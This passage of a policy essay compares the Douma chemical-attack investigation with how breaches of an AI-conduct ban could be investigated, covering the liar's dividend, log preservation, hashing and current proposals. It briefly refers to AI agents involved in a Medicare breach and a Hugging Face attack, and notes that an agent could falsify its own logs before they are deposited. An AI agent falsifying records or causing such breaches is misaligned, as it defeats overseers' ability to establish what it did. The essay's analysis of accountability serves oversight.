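When convincing fakes are common, a guilty party can dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling true stories about them misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals, then read a response that the researchers had written for the politician. In some responses the politician falsely called the story misinformation, and in others the politician apologised or stayed silent. The false claims raised support among voters of different parties, and worked better than apology or silence. They worked against text reports but had little effect against video, and they did not lower people's general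 trust in the media.

The finding about video may be out of date, because the experiments predate today's video generators. Even then, people were poor at spotting fakes. Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 studies in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* and found an average accuracy of about 55 per cent, close to guessing. Synthetic video can also keep misleading people after a correction. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning that the video was fake.

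These experiments concern individuals accused of misconduct, not states accused of breaking a treaty, so they are only a rough guide. But they suggest that AI cases are more vulnerable to denial than Douma was. Most evidence of what an AI system did is text, such as logs, transcripts and a company's summary of them, and false denials worked in the experiments when the evidence was text. Most people couldn't judge a server log for themselves, so they would have to decide whom to trust.

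Douma also shows a limit to technical remedies for fake video. Russia mainly claimed that people had acted out a scene in front of real cameras, not that the footage was computer-generated. A digital signature can prove that a particular camera recorded a video on a particular day, but not that the panic in the hospital had a real cause.

### Five things to settle in advance

Each of the main weaknesses in the Douma investigation suggests a rule for an agreement on AI, and each rule has a price.

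#### The power to name a culprit

The OPCW gained the power to name culprits only after the attack, by a divided vote whose legality Russia disputes. States negotiating a ban on AI conduct could write that power into the agreement, along with the standard of proof and a definition of intent.

The drawback is that governments that expect to be accused may stay out or insist on a veto. An agreement without the power could attract more members and still set a norm. But its members would then have to argue about who may investigate after a suspected breach, when some of them already know whom an investigation would hurt.

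#### Access within days

The FFM first entered Location 2 fourteen days after the attack. Wijk and colleagues reached OpenAI's offices on 29 July, sixteen days after the last events they examined. They found small gaps in many transcripts, often because the agents' working environments had been reset during the incident or between the incident and their visit.

Inspectors given quick access might see trade secrets, users' private conversations or, in a military system, information no government would show a foreigner. A rival could also make accusations just to trigger an inspection. A duty to preserve all records within hours of an allegation would be much less intrusive, and the inspection could wait until the parties had agreed how to protect secrets. The duty would not help against an operator willing to delete everything and accept the penalty.

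#### Records in other hands

Syria lost the cylinders while they were in its custody. AI companies could avoid a similar dispute by regularly depositing copies of their logs with an independent custodian. But the custodian would have to store an enormous volume of data, and keeping so much private information in one place would attract thieves.

A cheaper version uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing the file even slightly produces a different string. If a company deposits the hash of each day's logs, it can keep the contents secret, and investigators can later check whether anyone has altered them. But a hash cannot restore a deleted log or reveal an event that nobody logged. A log that an agent falsified before the deposit would also pass this check, so the logs must be recorded where the agent cannot reach them.

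#### Published technical annexes

The FFM never published its three studies of the cylinders, so Russia could question whether the studies existed. Anthropic invited a milder version of this suspicion by publishing no indicators.

Publishing them has drawbacks. It can show attackers how investigators caught them, identify victims who want privacy and describe unrepaired weaknesses. Most of these drawbacks fade with time, so an agreement could allow a delay but require publication by a fixed date. If something has to stay secret permanently, an independent reader could certify what kind of material is missing and whether it affects the conclusions, much as Wijk and colleagues did.

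#### A recorded route for dissent

The OPCW's managers tried to keep an engineer's paper out of the files, so when it leaked, his supporters could present it as a suppressed truth. An investigating body should accept a dissenting paper, give its author a dated receipt and publish a technical reply with the report. A one-page reply about the 500-metre assumption in 2019 would have helped the OPCW more than its 2020 inquiry into the leak did.

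Governments would quote such papers selectively, as Russia did, and weak dissent would gain some official standing. An author might also file late to delay a report, so there must be a filing deadline. These drawbacks are tolerable, since the OPCW suffered most of them anyway and got no credit for openness.

Pressure to soften findings can also be subtle. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Their admission is unusually candid, and it shows why investigators need an employer that does not depend on companies inviting it back.

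### How current proposals compare

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors who already know a company's systems could help preserve records quickly after an incident. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company hires its own auditor. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the companies may choose auditors before anyone has settled what they should check. Examining a company's controls also differs from establishing who did what in a disputed case.

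Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The prime minister's office said in November 2026 that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks are close to what was missing at Douma. But agreeing on them as principles would not give anyone the authority to enter a data centre or name the government responsible for a breach, and states would fight over those powers.

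Australia's plans go further. According to Information Age, the government wants a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. PM&C's review also recommended that the government consider a legal deadline for reporting misbehaviour by AI systems, which would address the 83 days. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where people able to do the checks would come from. That objection applies to every proposal here. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they considered often unreliable.

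The American and Australian measures are designed for companies with customers, assets and a reputation to lose. Neither would help much against a government that used its own AI system and denied it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Douma makes some AI cases look harder than they are. A complete log can show what a system did, on whose account and for what stated purpose, while no object at Douma could show all three. Logs also let a company find incidents that nobody suspected. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching old runs, but chemical inspectors have no comparable records to search for unreported attacks.

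Investigators may also be able to repeat an AI incident by putting the same model in the same situation many times and measuring how often it misbehaves. This is a stronger test than dropping one replica cylinder on a slab, but it requires the developer to keep and share the model. OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack, so the outside researchers could not query it.

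In other respects, a breach of a ban on AI conduct is harder to prove. Faking the residues in Douma would have required chemistry that nobody had yet published, but anyone with write access can fake an ordinary text log unless a hash or a copy exists elsewhere. A company's records also cover only the models it runs itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters its developer has published, and run it on private computers without keeping logs.

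OpenAI also behaved differently from Assad's government. It reported itself late and to the wrong inbox, but before outsiders had published anything about the Medicare portal. Assad's government, which had much more to lose, never admitted anything about Douma. If a state's breach of an AI ban killed people, the state's records would probably be as hard to obtain as the flight logs from Dumayr.
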